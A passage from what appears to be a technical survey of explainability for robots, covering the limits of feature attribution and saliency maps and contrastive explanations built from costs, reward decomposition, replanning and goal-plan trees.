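| Slows only for both together | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The operator's reading is right only for the controller that adds up the effects. In the example, removing one feature at a time gives the person a score of −0.2, which correctly answers the operator's question.

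### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the present output and the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.

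SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline input to the current one.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs are continuous, that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in any given way near the present input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition. The two yes-or-no inputs in the speed example do not meet the assumptions, but lidar readings do.

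Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a controller has, for example whether it speeds up or slows down as a nurse moves further away. The user sees only the attribution scores. Let the specificity be the rate of correct answers that the user can guarantee when the first behaviour is the true one, and the sensitivity the rate when the second is. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

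Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The proof changes the model's behaviour outside the situations the user is interested in. Suppose two controllers use only the distance to the nurse, who is three metres away. Both drive at 0.5 m/s and average 0.9 m/s over the baseline situations. Because distance is the only feature they use, completeness fixes its score at −0.4 in both cases. Yet if she steps back a little, one controller may speed up while the other slows down. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, a rich class of models contains one that has both.

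This result covers the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. None of the networks controlled a robot. A policy with 17 inputs resembles the tables more than the images, so gradients may be more useful for such a policy than the image results suggest.

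Despite these theorems, the scores give the right answer if the model is linear, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also try the change directly. In the speed example, one run with the person's input set to 0 gives 0.4 m/s. Broader questions need more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model responds to small changes in a group of ten features, provided its output never changes faster than its input. π0.5 needs 0.079 seconds for an action, so that many runs would take about 26 minutes one after another.

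### Tests on game-playing agents

Before these theorems, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps of agents trained by reinforcement learning. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment.

They then tested three such claims, using versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects and change the score. Because they changed the game rather than the pixels, the agent always saw a screen that the game could produce, whereas it never sees a blurred patch in normal play.

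In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The saliency map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, consistent with a popular belief that agents learn to open a tunnel and aim at it. But the highlight changed with the tunnel's position. It faded when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left, and moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore it. It grew stronger when they shifted the bricks to the right. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlight should have followed the tunnel wherever it went.

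The other two tests used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. In one, the map highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. Resetting, freezing, randomising or counting down the displayed score harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the highlight on the score stayed nearly the same. The map correctly indicated that the score mattered, but was useless for predicting how a change to the score would affect play. In the other test, measurements showed no consistent relationship between enemies' saliency and their distance from the player, although closer enemies had seemed to be highlighted more. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

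Atrey and colleagues found that plausible claims of this kind can fail when tested. They studied one type of agent in two games, so their results don't show how often such claims are wrong.

### Randomisation checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A method that produces much the same map either way can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

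Replacing the network's trained weights with random ones changed the maps of plain gradients, as it should. It also changed the maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same maps for trained and random weights. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

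Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost at once. Dropping the sign, as the Bonn display does with its slopes, would hide this breakdown from a viewer.

Later work found problems with the checks themselves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that maps can remain similar for a reason unrelated to the method's quality, because some structure from the input survives when the upper layers are random. A failed check is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but it does not prove that the method is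 faulty.

Researchers still use the checks, and new methods still fail them. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the weights in the network's last three layers left the ranking of values in SplitLRP's maps almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which a brain scanner appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish, proposes that researchers always compare an explanation with what the same method produces on a randomised network. It considers this a minimum test, because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well.

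### Recent tests on robots

In 2026, researchers began to compare attribution scores with interventions on vision-language-action models. *VLA-Trace* examined where OpenVLA directs its attention weights during simulated tasks. The image patch with the most attention lay on the robot or a relevant object about 96% of the time. Yet hiding the background lowered the average success rate of every model tested. A viewer who looked only at the patch with the most attention would miss the roughly 40% of OpenVLA's total attention that fell outside the robot and the relevant objects.

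Zhang and colleagues obtained more encouraging results with their blurring method. They altered irrelevant parts of 1,000 scenes and measured whether the map changed more when the robot's action changed more. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.78, depending on the alteration, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps. Some of this advantage comes from the design of the blurring method, since its scores measure changes in the action.

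They also calculated what share of the highest-scoring patches lay on irrelevant things such as walls and shadows. Across 41 tasks, those with a higher share tended to have a lower success rate (r = −0.77). This was the strongest correlation from the five cut-offs they tried. The tasks also included both familiar and new ones, which may explain part of the correlation. The result still suggests that scores from interventions can help predict which tasks a robot will fail, even if they don't predict its next movement.

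### How the baseline changes the scores

A different baseline input can change a score completely. For the robot that faces both a person and an obstacle, three reasonable baselines give these Shapley values:

| Baseline | Person | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Clear path | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Same scene without the person | −0.2 | 0 |
| Average over scenes where each is present half the time, independently | −0.15 | −0.15 |

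All of the scores are correct. They explain why the robot is slower than on a clear path, slower than it would be without the person, and slower than usual. Only the baseline without the person matches the operator's question. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) similarly argues for explicit baselines because they make clear which question is being asked. If a display omits the baseline, the operator can't tell which question the scores answer.

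The baseline can even reverse a sign. Integrated Gradients gives feature i the score

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dt

where b is the baseline and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the present input. Suppose a robot with a single lidar reading stops at 0 m, drives at 0.5 m/s when the reading is 3 m, and drives at 1.0 m/s when it is 10 m, the sensor's maximum. With a baseline of 0 m, a reading of 3 m has a score of +0.5. With a baseline of 10 m, it has a score of −0.5. Zero is a common default for images, where it means black, but for lidar it means that something is touching the sensor.

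The choice of baseline also affects measured quality. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs using a quality measure called DiffID (higher is better). DiffID was 0.156 with a black image as the baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. A common remedy, described in *FRInGe* (2026), is to average the attribution scores over many baselines taken from the data. This makes the scores more stable, but it changes the question to "why is the robot slower than usual?", which may not be what the operator wants to know.

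### Correlated sensors

Neighbouring lidar readings usually rise and fall together because the beams hit the same wall. Suppose a controller slows down fully if either of two neighbouring readings is short, as the controller in the top row of the earlier table does for either of two hazards. When both readings are short, Shapley values give each half the credit, but covering one sensor would not change the robot's speed. Removing one reading at a time gives both a score of zero, so an operator might wrongly conclude that the robot is ignoring the wall.

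Rankings of correlated readings are also unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two correlated features have equal effects and play the same causal role, any model in which one ranks above the other has an equally accurate counterpart in which the order is reversed. In its simulations, the order of two such features flipped about half the time, but it became stable when one feature had a sufficiently larger effect. An operator who sees a robot's left-hand sensor ranked above its right-hand one may therefore see the opposite order after a software update, even though the robot drives just as well.

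### Which output the scores explain

Even exact attribution scores can mislead if they explain the wrong output. For example, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek showed in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that Shapley values for a robot's estimate of its future reward need not have any relation to how the robot acts or how well it performs.

Two attribution scores can differ even if both concern the robot's actions. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) uses one score for how far the robot's path shifts when part of the input changes, and another for how strongly the model supports the actions it originally chose. Suppose hiding a doorway lowers the probability of "go forward" from 0.9 to 0.6. Support for the action drops a lot, but a robot that takes the most probable action still goes forward. An operator who wants to know whether the robot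 would take another route needs the path-based score.

### Scores as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of attribution reply that scores are meant to suggest what to test. Atrey and colleagues themselves call saliency maps an exploratory tool, and recommend turning each map into a claim that an experiment could refute. The claim should name what is highlighted, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour follows. For the corridor robot, the claim might be that the trolley has a high score because the robot has learned to check for room to pass, so it will steer round the nurse if the trolley is gone. Someone can then remove the trolley in a simulator and see whether the robot does so.

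Attribution scores can help researchers choose what to test in a large model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 receives three camera views of 256 patches each, so testing every patch separately would take 768 runs for each moment. Their method gives a rough ranking after 100 runs, and researchers can then test the few objects at the top. Ranking is less useful for a controller with 17 inputs, where testing each change directly takes 17 runs and gives a more useful answer. A ranking can also leave out the real cause, in which case researchers won't think to test it.

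The test has to match the question. Changing one input for one moment shows only the robot's immediate response. *IMPACT-VLA* argues that learning how a change affects the whole task requires following its consequences to the end. That takes time and a simulator or spare robot. A supervisor watching a robot slow down in a corridor has none of these, so unless a developer has already run the tests, the supervisor has only an untested hypothesis.

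## Contrastive explanations that compare costs and rewards

A planner that minimises a cost can calculate that cost for any route, including one that the operator had in mind. If the cost is a sum of named parts, such as length and risk, a program can answer a contrastive question by calculating each part for the planner's route (the fact) and the operator's route (the foil), then reporting which parts are lower for the fact.

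Suppose a hospital delivery robot can reach a ward by three routes. Its planner adds up the costs of length, risk to people and turning for each route, and picks the one with the lowest total.

| Route | Length | Risk to people | Turning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 3 | 35 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 2 | 40 |
| C | 28 | 2 | 12 | 42 |

The robot takes route A, and an operator who expected B, the shortest route, asks why. Route A has a cost 10 higher than B's for length and 1 higher for turning, but 16 lower for risk, so the answer is that A is less risky for people. Another operator expected C. Routes A and C have the same risk, and A's cost is 2 higher for length but 9 lower for turning, so the answer for this operator is that A involves less turning.

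Neither answer mentions length, although length makes up 30 of A's 35 points. A is longer than both alternatives, so its length is no reason to choose it. An operator who saw only the breakdown of A's cost might well think A was chosen because of its length.

The points include the weights a developer chose. If the developer halved the weight of risk, A's cost would be 34 and B's 31, and the robot would take B. An operator can therefore accept that the robot chose A for its lower risk and still think the weights are wrong.

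### How many reasons to give

An operator could read all the differences if the reward had three parts, but some robots and programs have rewards with many more. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues mention a program for the video game Dota 2 whose reward had over ten parts. To keep explanations short, they define a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages.

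Let Δ_c be the fact's advantage over the foil on part c, which is negative if the foil does better. The disadvantages add up to d, and the explanation reports the set MSX⁺:

d = Σ |Δ_c| over all parts with Δ_c < 0

MSX⁺ = the smallest set of parts whose advantages add up to more than d

A program can find this set by adding advantages, starting with the largest, until the total exceeds d. Compared with route B, route A has disadvantages of 10 for length and 1 for turning, so d is 11. Its advantage of 16 in risk exceeds d on its own.

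The explanation also includes the disadvantages that make every advantage in MSX⁺ necessary. To find them, the program adds up all the advantages in MSX⁺ except the smallest to get a total, v, then finds the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than v. If MSX⁺ contains only one advantage, v is 0 and the largest disadvantage is enough. The full explanation is then that A is less risky than B, although A is longer.

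An example with five parts shows why the disadvantages matter. Suppose another planner compares route A with a route D:

| Part of the cost | Advantage of A over D |
|---|---|
| Risk to people | 9 |
| Turning | 6 |
| Noise | 2 |
| Doors to open | −2 |
| Length | −10 |

The disadvantages add up to 12. The 9 points for risk do not outweigh them, but the 15 points for risk and turning together do. Turning has to be included because the 10 points for length would outweigh risk alone. The explanation therefore leaves out noise and doors and gives only three differences: A involves less risk and less turning, although it is longer.

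If the fact is better on every part, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, which tells the user that there was no trade-off.

The number of reasons in an explanation also depends on how the developer divided the cost. Suppose the hospital planner had separate costs for risk to patients and risk to staff, and each was 8 points lower on A than on B. Neither alone would outweigh the 11 points against A, so the explanation would have to name both.

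### A collision-avoidance system for ships

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) compares costs to explain how an automated vessel avoids other traffic. A human supervisor either approves the system's proposed manoeuvre or takes over the controls.

The system's planner simulates a set of candidate trajectories, each of which changes the autopilot's speed and course settings by a constant amount. It predicts where the other vessels will go, calculates the cost of each candidate and chooses the one with the lowest cost. The vessel follows the chosen trajectory for five seconds, and then the planner runs again.

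The cost is the sum of seven terms. Two penalise changes from the vessel's previous speed and course. The other five are listed below with the measures the system uses to describe them. COLREGs are the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

| Cost term | Measure for the supervisor |
|---|---|
| Risk of collision with moving obstacles | Distance at the closest point of approach |
| Compliance with the COLREGs | Number of the rule |
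| Transition cost linked to the COLREGs | Transition behaviour |
| Deviation from the autopilot's speed | Speed offset |
| Deviation from the autopilot's course | Course offset |

The system compares the proposed manoeuvre with two foils. One is the original route, which the vessel would follow if it kept to the autopilot's settings. The other comes from a constrained search, which keeps only the candidates with a certain characteristic, such as a turn to port, a lower speed or a path closer to the original route, and selects the one with the lowest cost. In the hospital example, a search for routes shorter than A would leave B and C, and B would be the foil because it has the lower cost. Jose and colleagues chose a suitable characteristic for each traffic scene themselves, but note that other systems often leave this choice to the user.

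For each foil, the system then selects the one cost term that the proposed manoeuvre reduces most:

f_exp = the term f with the lowest value of f(fact) − f(foil)

When route A is compared with route B, this rule selects risk, as the minimal sufficient explanation does. But the rule always gives one reason, even if that reason is insufficient. It would also select risk when A is compared with route D, although the 9 points for risk do not outweigh the 12 points against A. A supervisor given only this reason might wonder why it was enough.

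The value of a cost term means little to a navigator, so the system inserts the matching nautical measure into a sentence template. A supervisor might read that the proposed turn keeps the vessel 300 metres from the nearest ship, compared with 80 metres on the original route.

Supervisors need time to read an explanation before the vessel acts. The system therefore simulates the traffic ahead in five-second steps until the planner first departs from the autopilot's settings, then displays the explanation for that future moment. The screen shows all three trajectories on a map, with their courses and speeds in a table beside it.

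Jose and colleagues tried the system with four experienced mariners who held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates. Each officer watched four videos of simulated traffic on a ferry route, two with a single other vessel and two with several. The officers could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the proposed manoeuvre. The simulated vessel was a small, agile eight-metre boat, and the other vessels kept to a straight line.

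On scales from 0 to 10, the officers generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and for understanding its reasoning. They also liked having an alternative manoeuvre to compare with the proposal. They were less sure that the explanations contained enough information to make a decision. Jose and colleagues think this may be partly because the screen lacked the electronic charts, radar plots and camera views that navigators normally have.

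The answers about reaction speed suggested a higher workload, probably because the explanations gave the officers more to read. One officer paid little attention to them in the first scene because the trajectory on the map was clear enough. Another thought they could be useful, and even shorten reaction times, when several ships were involved. Explanations were also suggested for large ships, which respond slowly, so the choice of manoeuvre has greater consequences.

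One officer considered alternatives with a lower speed unnecessary, because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves.

The officers accepted the proposed manoeuvre in 12 of the 16 trials. Three of the four refusals came in a scene with two vessels approaching head-on. The officers who refused wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that breaks a COLREGs rule. None of the seven cost terms covers an agreement made by radio, so they could not judge whether their own idea was better by comparing costs. The officer who accepted the manoeuvre in that scene said the alternatives had helped with the decision.

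Nobody in the study supervised the system without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations improved any decision. Jose and colleagues also warn that the novelty of the display may have raised the ratings. They suggest that future systems could provide explanations on request.

### Replanning under the operator's constraint

The ship's planner has a ready-made set of alternatives to search, but a task planner, which arranges long sequences of actions for one or more robots, usually has no complete alternative plan available. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) therefore turn the operator's question into a constraint, run the same planner again, and use the new plan as the foil.

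The program writes the constraint into the planning problem, so the planner needs no changes. To forbid an action, the program adds a fact such as "this action has not happened" to the starting situation and to the goal. The action deletes that fact, so no plan containing the action can reach the goal. To require an action, the program adds a fact to the goal that only this action can make true. Any plan for the restricted problem also works for the original one.

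In one example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to move two pallets. Tom prepares the shelves while Jerry carries both pallets, and the plan takes about 20.0 minutes. After preparing the last shelf, Tom drives to another shelf where it has nothing to do, and an operator might ask why.

The planner runs again without that move and returns a plan that takes 23.5 minutes. In this plan, Tom blocks Jerry at the last shelf, so Tom has to go back and fetch the second pallet itself. The apparently pointless move in the original plan cleared the way for Jerry.

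The program does not state this reason, so the operator has to infer it from a display of the two plans side by side, with their total costs and with the differences in colour. Krarup and colleagues tested the display on 20 volunteers. Ten saw the highlighted differences and costs, and ten saw only the two plans. The median satisfaction score was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. Some participants in the first group still wanted the logic behind an action, or an argument for choosing one thing over another. The study measured satisfaction, so it does not show which group understood the plan better.

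A replanned foil can also satisfy the constraint without answering what the operator meant to ask. In response to the question of why Tom does not prepare shelf 4, the planner returned a plan in which Tom prepares the shelf and nobody uses it. Krarup and colleagues then required the action to contribute to the goal. In the resulting plan, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4, picks it up again and carries on, which takes 29.0 minutes. Preparing the shelf now contributes to the delivery, but the plan would still work without the detour. An operator who wanted to know whether shelf 4 could be useful learns little from either plan.

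Speed matters too, because operators may ask several questions in a row. In a test with 840 constrained problems, the planner failed to solve 86 within the time limit. The median increase in planning time was less than four seconds for every type of problem tested. In another test, 20 of 30 problems remained solvable after 12 constraints were added one after another.

A preliminary study by Krarup and colleagues suggests that the method suits the questions people ask about plans. Fifteen participants asked 168 questions about three plans, and about 90% of the questions were contrastive. Wachowiak and colleagues found that less than 3% of questions for household robots were contrastive. Part of the gap comes from how the questions were counted. In 75 of the 168 questions, participants asked why an action was in the plan at all, and Krarup and colleagues counted these as contrastive by taking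 the foil to be a plan without that action.

### Finding the cause of a difference between plans

Comparing two plans shows how they differ, but not always why. Suppose a planner makes a delivery with Truck 1 and the operator asks why it did not use Truck 2. The new plan with Truck 2 takes longer because that truck follows a longer route. The operator may then ask why Truck 2 cannot take the shorter route, and the answer may be that a bridge on that route has a weight limit.

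*Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, by Krarup, Coles and colleagues, describes a method that searches for such causes automatically. It removes details from both the original problem and the constrained one, producing simplified versions called abstractions, until the difference in plan quality is as small as possible. If the trucks are equally fast without the weight limit, the limit explains the difference.

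Two measures describe how good an abstraction is. Let M be the cost of the original plan and D the difference in cost between the original and constrained plans. Let M′ and D′ be the same quantities after the simplification. Then

convergence = 1 − D′ / D

perturbation = (M − M′) / M

An ideal abstraction has a convergence of 1, meaning the difference disappears, and a perturbation of 0, meaning the original plan costs the same as before. For the hospital robot, the difference in cost between A and B, D, is 5. If the planner ignores risk, B costs 22 and becomes the best route, whether or not the operator insists on it. D′ is therefore 0 and the convergence is 1. However, the cost of the best route falls from 35 to 22, which is a perturbation of 0.37. Ignoring risk explains the difference, but it also changes the robot's choice from A to B.

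*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether people explain plans in this way. The researchers gave 20 participants four planning problems and asked them to explain why a constrained plan was worse or why no plan existed. In one problem, a driver had to deliver meat that would spoil after 21 minutes without refrigeration. A typical explanation for the unrefrigerated truck's longer route was that it had to visit the butcher first because the meat would spoil.

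Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described the difference. Krarup and colleagues matched 151 of the 160 (94%) to at least one abstraction. They found 265 abstractions, and 60% of these removed the difference completely. About 80% of the abstractions that removed it also left the cost of the original plan unchanged. More than half of the 151 explanations relied on more than one abstraction, so people often gave more than one reason.

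People's explanations were not always right, since forty-eight of the abstractions had no effect on the difference. For example, some participants blamed the time a satellite needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this during other actions. The study shows how people explain plans, but not necessarily which explanations would help them understand one. The companion paper by Krarup, Coles and colleagues, *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, uses the results to guide the automatic search towards the kinds of causes that people cite.

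### Rewards and consequences in learned policies

A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually combines all its rewards into one number, so its value estimates cannot show whether a robot swerved to avoid an obstacle or to get closer to its goal. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead train a separate estimate Q_c for each type of reward. The total value of action a in situation s is then

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

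and the advantage of the fact over the foil on reward type c is

Δ_c = Q_c(s, fact) − Q_c(s, foil)

Rewards are subtracted in the opposite order from costs because a higher reward is better. A Shapley calculation can attribute the difference in reward between slowing down and steering round the nurse to an input, in this case the trolley, while reward decomposition attributes it to an objective, such as avoiding collisions.

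The separate estimates are useful only if they describe what the robot will go on to do. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, trains each estimate as if the robot would pursue only that type of reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with gold, cliffs, a monster and a treasure that ends the game. The program reached the square below the treasure and then kept moving into a wall.

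The separate estimates showed that the program never took the treasure because it predicted both gold and the treasure for every move that kept the game going. It acted on these estimates but never received the predicted gold. An explanation can therefore give the real reasons for a decision and still mislead a reader about its consequences.

To avoid this, Juozapaitis and colleagues assume that the program will next take the action a⁺ with the highest total value. They move each estimate towards

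r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct values for the best policy if the program can store a separate value for every situation and action. The proof does not cover neural networks, although the networks they trained in the grid world came close to the correct values.

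Splitting the reward does not always harm learning, even with the older method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared this method with training on an undivided reward in a highway-driving environment and found comparable learning.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also examined a simulated Moon landing. Close to the landing pad, the minimal sufficient explanation for whether the lander fired its main engine consisted of speed and distance from the pad, not the danger of crashing, which one would expect to matter most there. Speed and distance were shaping rewards, which developers add to make learning easier. A developer who sees this explanation can check whether the shaping rewards have displaced the real objective.

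van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, argue that numerical rewards mean little to most users. They propose comparing what would happen under two policies. In their example, a program crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up.

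The method first turns the question into a foil policy. It adds a bonus Q_I to the learned value Q_t of the actions that the user suggested:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The bonus shrinks with distance from the current situation, so the foil policy gradually returns to the learned one. A model of the environment then simulates both policies. Trained classifiers translate the simulated situations and outcomes into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to a trap", and the explanation lists the consequences that occur under only one policy.

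The bonus favours the suggested actions but does not always force the program to take them. The simulated foil is therefore more sensible than one based on a literal reading of the question might be, but it may differ from what the user had in mind.

In a pilot survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for this grid. They preferred detailed explanations to brief ones. They also preferred explanations of the whole policy to explanations of single actions, perhaps partly because the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid.

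### Selecting the decisions to explain

Explaining every move on a route becomes tedious. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) explains only critical states, where the results of the best and worst actions differ by more than a chosen threshold. In the paper's example, a robot on a grid map can move east or south from square 10. Each move succeeds with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The expected remaining distance is about 5.7 squares if it tries to go east and 9.7 if it tries south. The difference of 4 exceeds the threshold, so the square is critical.

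The program can give two reasons for going east. The first is that east leads to the shortest route. Chen and colleagues call this kind of reason, based on a move's effect on the result, responsibility. The second is based on constrictiveness, which concerns the choices left after a move. Going east leaves four options at later critical squares while going south leaves two, so the program reports that east gives the most flexible route.

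Chen and colleagues asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks, to rate how well they understood each explanation of a route on three maps and how much they trusted the explanation to be correct. Adding the reason about the shortest route to a statement of the move raised both ratings. Adding the reason about flexibility raised understanding but had little effect on trust, perhaps because flexibility is less directly connected to reaching the destination.

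Leaving out the less important moves saved time but lowered both ratings. A list of every move was preferred by 57.7% of workers, and a list of the critical ones by 26.3%. Chen and colleagues had expected an explanation that combined critical moves with both kinds of reason to improve understanding. It did not, although workers spent much less time on it than on the full list.

The workers did not have to predict any of the robot's moves. The sentences also did not state the foil, so a worker who read that east led to the shortest route could not tell how much longer the route through the south would have been.

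### When comparing costs does not work

A comparison of costs makes sense only if the robot could carry out both options. A path through a table may be short, but its low cost is irrelevant. Brandão and colleagues therefore check the constraints before they compare costs. Brandão and colleagues let a user draw an expected path B for a robot arm. If B is infeasible, the program searches for a feasible path C that minimises

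cost(C) + α Σ_t ‖C(t) − B(t)‖²

The sum measures how far C departs from B over time, and α sets its weight. The program then prompts the user to confirm whether they meant C, and compares C with the planner's path A. In one experiment, a simulated Toyota robot had to grasp a handle, and the foil was an approach from the front. The suggested path caused a small collision behind the robot, so the program found a nearby collision-free path and reported that A had a lower cost.

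Sometimes no nearby alternative exists. In the warehouse, an operator might ask why Tom prepares shelf 6 instead of picking up a pallet there. If Tom picked up the pallet, both robots would be holding pallets with no shelf ready, and a robot cannot prepare a shelf while holding a pallet. The deliveries would then be impossible, which a difference in cost cannot express.

The foil may also be better than the fact. Many planners stop before they have found the best plan, and an operator may spot an improvement. On the harder problems that Krarup and colleagues tested, many constraints led to better plans than the original. The largest improvement cut a plan's duration from 256 to 171 units, even though the program had generated the questions without looking for weaknesses in the plan. In such cases, the operator needs to know that the planner missed a better option, and should probably use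 it.

Brandão and colleagues' program gives explanations of this kind. If C costs less than A, it reports that the planner would have needed a starting guess closer to C. For a planner with a time limit, the program reruns the search for longer. In one test, the planner had 10 seconds and missed a path round the left of a table, which it found after about 30 seconds. Twenty-nine experienced roboticists gave these explanations a median satisfaction score of 6 out of 7. Three of them said the explanation should also include the reason the other path took longer to find, such as a narrow gap along it.

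The ship's supervisors could not discover a better manoeuvre in this way. Both foils come from the candidates that the planner has already compared, so the proposed manoeuvre always has the lowest cost or ties for it. A learned policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value has the same limitation, because the foil is never better by the policy's own estimates, even if those estimates are wrong.

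An explicit cost can also be meaningless to the operator. In the experiment with the handle, the cost was the sum of the squared changes in the robot's configuration between successive points on the path. An operator who wanted to know why the arm did not approach from the front would learn little from hearing that this sum was lower. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) gives a language model access to explanations written for proficient users, so that other people can ask about them more flexibly. But translating a cost into simpler terms can lose information. If a ship's collision cost depends on speed as well as distance, two manoeuvres may pass equally close to another vessel and still differ in cost, and a supervisor who sees only the distances would find no reason to prefer either.

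These explanations split cost or value estimates into parts, so they cannot be used for a controller that outputs movements without such estimates. Explanations for that kind of robot have to use something else, such as rules, a causal model or simulated outcomes. When a policy does estimate rewards, a developer normally has to separate them before training, because a single learned total does not show how much each part contributed.

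## Contrastive explanations from rules, causal models and simulation

A delivery robot without cost or value estimates may follow rules instead, such as steering round an obstacle if there is room to pass. To explain why it took one action rather than another, a program has to find the condition that would have led to the other action.

### Agents with goals and plans

Winikoff's method for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions uses the agent's goal-plan tree, a diagram of its goals and the ways to achieve them. The leaves are actions, each with a precondition that must hold beforehand and a postcondition that holds afterwards. The other nodes are goals. Some require all their children, in a fixed order or in any order. Others require only one child, and each child may have a condition, such as having money, that must hold before the agent can choose it.

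In the paper's example, an agent wants coffee and can get it in three ways. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann, a colleague, has free, decent coffee in her office, but the agent can get it only when she is in. The shop sells good, expensive coffee. Ann is out, so the agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen, although it has money and could have borrowed a card.

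The full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" contains six factors. If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two remain:

| Factor | Type | Kept when the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| It had its own card | Belief | Yes |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
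| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Preference | Yes |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | No |

To shorten the answer, the program finds the point in the tree where the paths to the fact and the foil separate. It removes the goals and conditions above that point, because they apply to both actions. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the user would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising.

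How many factors the rules leave out depends on where the paths separate. If the user asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the paths separate at the top of the tree, and the rules keep all six factors, including the agent's preference for its own card over a colleague's, which has nothing to do with the shop.

Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, using 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes, up to five levels, and two to five children per goal. He compared the two lengths for every action and every valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant, however long the full one became. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter on two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for logistics.

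The test assumed that the program knew the foil. It also measured only length, and the conditions in a random tree have no meaning, so the test cannot show whether the remaining factors are the ones a person would need.

### Finding the value at which a decision flips

Robots often base decisions on measurements, such as a distance, instead of yes-or-no conditions. An explanation then has to include the value at which the decision would change. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà describe a way to find this value. They used it on a robot that tried to start conversations in the entrance hall of a university building.

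The robot calculates a score for each person it sees:

score = confidence × engagement

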